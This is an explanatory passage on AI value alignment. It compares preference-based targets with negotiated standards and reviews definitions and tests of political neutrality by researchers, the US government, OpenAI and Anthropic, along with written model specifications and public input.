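Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. This challenges the assumption made so far that people have preferences, actual or idealised, and that the difficulty is finding them. They call "preference" a thin concept because it describes how someone ranks options without explaining why. It can also mean several things, including a tendency to choose an option, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour. These conflict for Dana, who tends to choose cigarettes and may like them, but judges that she would be better off without them.

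They think preferences come from people's more basic reasons and values, such as health, honesty or beauty. On their account, a person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't weigh them. Somebody choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may find neither better, without finding them equally good. A reward function has to give each option a number, so it must either rank one above the other or make them tie, and both misrepresent her if she has no ranking.

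Idealisation doesn't fully solve this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that informed preferences are a reasonable target when people change their minds because they have learned something. But people's preferences also change through drift, deliberate effort or adaptation to bad circumstances. If Dana takes up painting and comes to care about it more than her career, her later preferences aren't better informed than her earlier ones. An AI system that had to satisfy her preferences would need another reason to favour either set.

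They recommend aligning AI systems with standards that suit their roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate those standards. In their view, existing training methods already do something like this. An annotator who compares two answers to a stranger's question is usually judging which is more helpful or less harmful according to her instructions, not which she would like to receive. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that the usual methods fix the judgements at the time of collection, so a deployed model keeps following them while its users and the world change.

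Teaching a model standards rather than preferences makes a difference, even though standards partly reflect preferences, since people will negotiate for the standards they prefer. If annotators apply a written standard of honesty, a developer can check their judgements against the text and ask them to explain a disagreement, without having to infer a hidden reward function. The developer still needs an assumption about when annotators make mistakes, but it is a much smaller one than a theory of everything that people want.

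The theorem still applies when the system has to help a particular person, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that even an ideal assistant has to learn what each user prefers. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to order cigarettes the day after saying she wants to quit. If the standard is to respect her requests, the assistant would place the order. If it is to help people live by their own values, the assistant might first remind her that she wants to quit. Whoever negotiates the standard will have to decide how much weight to give her request against her earlier statement.

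## Can a neutrality rule or a written constitution avoid the choice?

A developer who doesn't want to decide whose values are right could train a model to give answers that people on both sides of a dispute accept. If a user asks whether a city should move money from its police to social services, such an answer seems to require no opinion about policing and no theory of what anyone really wants. Another developer might write down principles and train the model to follow them, so that less depends on which annotators signed up.

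### Maximum equal approval

The simplest idea of neutrality is that a model shouldn't change anyone's political opinions. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that this would backfire, because a model trained not to affect how people plan to vote might hide facts or lie to stop them from changing their minds. In a 2024 experiment that Stray cites, conversations with language models shifted people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. He doesn't think this proves the models were biased, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

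Stray proposes that a model should give the answer that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their view, with that percentage as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval. Suppose a survey about the police question gives these results.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for moving the money | 80% | 30% |
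| Argues against moving it | 35% | 78% |
| Gives one paragraph to each side | 67% | 65% |
| Refuses to discuss it | 40% | 40% |

The refusal gets equal approval from both sides, but the rule excludes it because the two-paragraph answer gets higher approval from each. None of the other three answers beats another on both sides, so the rule selects the one with the smallest gap between the sides, which is the two-paragraph answer at 2 points.

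Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, express the rule as a formula. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval of an answer y, the neutral answer is

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

Here P is the Pareto frontier, the set of answers for which pleasing one side more would mean pleasing the other less.

The result depends on how someone defines the sides. Suppose a quarter of the supporters want to abolish the police, and someone writes a three-paragraph answer that includes their view.

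| Answer | Other supporters | Abolitionists | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paragraphs | 80% | 28% | 65% |
| Three paragraphs | 60% | 60% | 52% |

If the abolitionists count as supporters, the two-paragraph answer still wins, by 67% to 60% among supporters and 65% to 52% among opponents. If they count as a third side, the three-paragraph answer wins on the same opinions, because the gap between the most and least satisfied sides is 8 points for that answer and 52 points for the two-paragraph one.

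Someone also has to decide how much each side counts. The rule gives a side with 5% of the population the same weight as one with 95%. Stray and colleagues accept that it might sometimes be better for each side's approval to be proportional to its size. They also limit the rule to disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and exclude factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. That is sensible, but many disputes involve both values and facts. For example, some people oppose a carbon tax because they don't believe the climate is changing.

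### A test with 7,434 Americans

Stray and colleagues tested the rule on 20 divisive issues in the United States. For each issue, they adapted ten questions from Reddit posts and generated eight answers to every question. Five were ordinary answers from different companies' models. GPT wrote the other three, which were one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side. Participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

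The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
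| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and every issue had some answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. Encouragingly, this shows that people who disagree about a policy can agree about how a model should discuss it. But equal approval isn't enough. The average gap between the two sides' approval of Grok's ordinary answers was only 0.01, yet those answers reached the Pareto frontier on just one issue. On the rest, another answer pleased at least one side more without pleasing the other less.

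Balanced answers lose more approval on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to hearing the other side at all.

The wording of the rating question also matters. Stray's original rule depends on whether people think an answer fairly includes their view, whereas the main results measure approval. Approval and fairness ratings were strongly correlated, but participants rated an answer that argued only for their own side about as fair as a balanced one. One side's fairness ratings are therefore a poor test of neutrality unless people on the other side also rate the answer, as Stray's rule requires.

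Stray and colleagues defined the sides of each issue by searching past surveys for a question that captured the main disagreement. For abortion, one side thinks it should be legal in all or most cases and the other thinks it should be illegal in all or most cases. This puts someone who would allow abortion only after rape on the same side as someone who would never allow it. But a single left-right division would have been cruder, because opinions on some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, were only weakly related to the main liberal-conservative divide.

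### Approximate neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no model can be completely neutral, because a moderate answer is also a political position and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. The idea of neutrality itself depends on values like tolerance, which some people reject. One of Stray and colleagues' participants considered a balanced answer about school vouchers biased for including the other side at all, objecting that "There are not two sides of this coin".

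These arguments show that there is no answer everybody must accept as neutral. They are weaker against maximum equal approval, which requires only broad agreement from each side, not a neutral midpoint.

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, a model could refuse to answer, state a related fact such as the ages of schoolchildren, present all the reasonable views, or give an opinion and label it as biased. Each has drawbacks. Stating that schools now get 30% of the budget may seem to endorse that figure, and presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that in Fisher and colleagues' test of nine models on 7,314 political questions, refusals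 scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness.

The eight methods also approximate different kinds of neutrality. "Uniform neutrality" means giving all users much the same answer, whatever the model knows about them. "Reflective neutrality" means giving each user a model that shares their leanings. A conservative and a liberal who asked about school spending would get similar answers under the first method and probably opposite answers under the second. A developer who wants to be as neutral as possible still has to choose which kind of neutrality to aim for.

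### The US government's definition

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies only to models the government buys. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" on the private market.

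That December, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued instructions for carrying out the order. The instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), require a model to satisfy two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" means that the model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it is nonpartisan and that its developers don't intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

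The ban on building in judgements concerns what developers intend. If a company hires annotators from a single city and its model picks up their politics by accident, the company hasn't broken the ban, even though the model may be as partisan as one made that way on purpose. The ban is also hard to check because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, outsiders can't fully know a decision-maker's intentions.

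The order isn't neutral about ideology either. The White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025) calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "one of the most pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies it wants to keep out of AI. The order says that such ideologies distort what models tell people, so a supporter could defend it as protecting accuracy. Accuracy is a good reason to object to false statements, which the truth-seeking principle already covers. It doesn't settle whether a model that recommends job candidates should aim for a diverse shortlist, because people who agree on all the facts can disagree about that.

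In practice, Vought mostly requires documentation. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way to report biased outputs. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of political prompts, but Vought sets no passing score. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on applying the principles to its contracts. Vought's instructions expire after two years unless the budget office extends them.

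### How companies test for political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, mostly from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural disputes. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

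- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias, but most replies have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of replies were political, up to 1% of those could be biased.

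OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity, but even these didn't score zero for bias. Either the answers fell short of the standard or the grading model interpreted it differently. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the answers and built the grader, so the test can show how closely its models follow OpenAI's idea of objectivity, but not whether people outside the company would find them objective.

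Anthropic tested political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning prompt, according to *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*. Fortune (2025) reports that the aim was to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, as *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports.

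A version of Claude did the main grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 graded 250 of the prompts as a check. The graders differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. So the graders disagreed partly about what even-handedness is. Anthropic acknowledges that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes.

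Stray and colleagues criticise the companies for considering only a left-right divide, leaving key terms undefined and not asking people to judge the answers. They also call the tests proprietary, which seems unfair to Anthropic, since it published its method for others to use. The researchers' own results suggest that asking people matters. The GPT and Claude models they tested were newer than the ones in the companies' reports, and both got more approval from liberals. This doesn't prove the companies' scores wrong, because a model can treat two requests equally well and still please one side more.

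| Definition | Population | Construct | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | Americans on each side of an issue, recruited online | Approval of an answer | Equal approval, as high as possible |
| US government | Unspecified | Truthfulness, and the absence of deliberate partisan judgements | Each agency decides whether a vendor complies |
| OpenAI | Prompts in American English, from liberal to conservative | Five faults in how a model answers | A model combines the faults into one score |
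| Anthropic | Paired prompts from the left and the right | Equal depth, engagement and quality | A model compares the two answers |

### Comparing models with opinion polls

Another approach is to ask a model the same survey questions as the public and compare the answers. Researchers have done this since at least 2023, and Stray says models have generally scored as left-libertarian on political quizzes. Opinion polls seem to offer an objective standard because the public's answers are recorded.

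But matching the public isn't obviously neutral. In the evenly split country from earlier, where 55% of people approve of a certain output, a model that matched the public perfectly would answer "approve" in 55% of conversations and "disapprove" in the rest, so different users would get opposite answers to the same question. As Stray and colleagues point out, researchers don't usually argue that either the public's distribution of opinion or the zero point of a political quiz is neutral.

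The measurements are also unreliable. Khan and colleagues found in 2025 that changing only the format of the questions can change the values a model appears to hold. Most of these tests are multiple choice, whereas users usually ask open-ended questions. A model might choose "strongly agree" on a quiz about gun control but carefully explain both sides in conversation.

### Putting the standard in writing

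A developer could accept that neutrality requires a choice and publish the choice as a constitution or model specification, a document that describes how its models should behave. Annotators can then judge answers by the document instead of by their own preferences. Another model can also do much of the judging, as in constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022.

A written constitution moves the most important decisions from annotators to the people who write it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes to its specification, that dozens of employees have written parts of it, and that staff from several departments approve the final text. The writers also consider the company's interests, since one of the three goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". That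 goal is reasonable for a company, but it isn't an estimate of what people value.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document is now organised around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Few people would object to any of these, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that they often conflict.

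*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about one such conflict. The passage limits how far a model may act on what a better-informed user would want. In its example, a user wants to send an angry email and might regret it later. The model may raise this possibility and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. By this standard, Dana's assistant could remind her that she wants to quit smoking, but it would presumably order the cigarettes if she still asked for them.

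Other authors decide differently. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. He also criticises OpenAI for removing a section on loving humanity as if it were only a matter of style, and for choosing new examples whose answers are too obvious to guide a model in difficult cases.

A written standard leaves some of the choice to whoever applies it, because difficult cases require interpretation. OpenAI built a model to rank answers according to its specification and found that a sentence like "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" could lead to different rankings depending on how the model read it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) concludes that, because the specification leaves so much open, "an unbiased or objective determination isn't feasible".

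### Asking the public

A company could let the public write the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting constitution. This project, Collective Constitutional AI, gave ordinary people a much larger role than annotators usually have, but the organisers still chose the country and decided how much agreement a principle needed to be included.

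In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI, and explained their choices. A third of the participants were in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of the model applying its specification, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

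The 80% doesn't purely measure support for the document. The ranking model had already learned from human preference data, so its rankings might have matched people's partly for that reason. Participants also never saw the specification, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether its proposed changes reflected what they meant.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. Some of its reasons concerned things participants weren't asked to consider, such as whether a permissive rule could allow large-scale political manipulation. These are good reasons for a company to keep the final decision, but keeping it meant that participants, in Coyne's terms, supplied evidence and had no authority over the result. OpenAI also said it was less likely to change the rules highest in its hierarchy, so the public had least influence over the rules that users can't override.

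### Legitimate without being unbiased

The best defence of written principles is that they might be legitimate even if they favour some values over others, because the people who chose them published them, gave reasons for them and let others challenge them. Similarly, people can accept the result of a fair election without believing that the better candidate won.

OpenAI says greater intelligence won't show a model how to trade one value against another, so people need a public standard they can debate. If the only instruction were to be "helpful and safe", the model would set the limits itself, and nobody could argue about where they should be. A public standard also lets users tell whether an odd reply is a mistake or what the company intended.

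Companies usually don't choose annotators to represent the public and then follow their judgements, which weakens the argument that thousands of annotators are more democratic than a few dozen employees. Users also seldom learn who the annotators were or what instructions they had. A published document is at least open to criticism from people who had no part in writing it.

But people who can criticise a rule can't necessarily change it. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback, yet its staff approve the final text and most people affected by its models have no vote. The US government's principles have a better claim to legitimacy in this respect, even though they are openly partisan about DEI. They come from an elected president and apply to what the government itself buys, so voters can eventually replace the person responsible.

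With a written standard, a company can also check annotators' judgements for bias. Suppose its rule is that a model shouldn't volunteer its own opinion about abortion. Annotators compare 1,000 pairs of replies in which one reply breaks this rule. In 200 of the pairs they prefer the reply that breaks it, so 20% of the labels are wrong by the company's standard. If 180 of those 200 replies support legal abortion, the annotators are probably also favouring one side, although to be sure the company would need to know how many of the 1,000 rule-breaking replies took each side. Anyone with the rule and the data could repeat the calculation. But correcting all 200 labels wouldn't answer someone who thinks a model should say what it believes about abortion, because that person objects to the rule itself.
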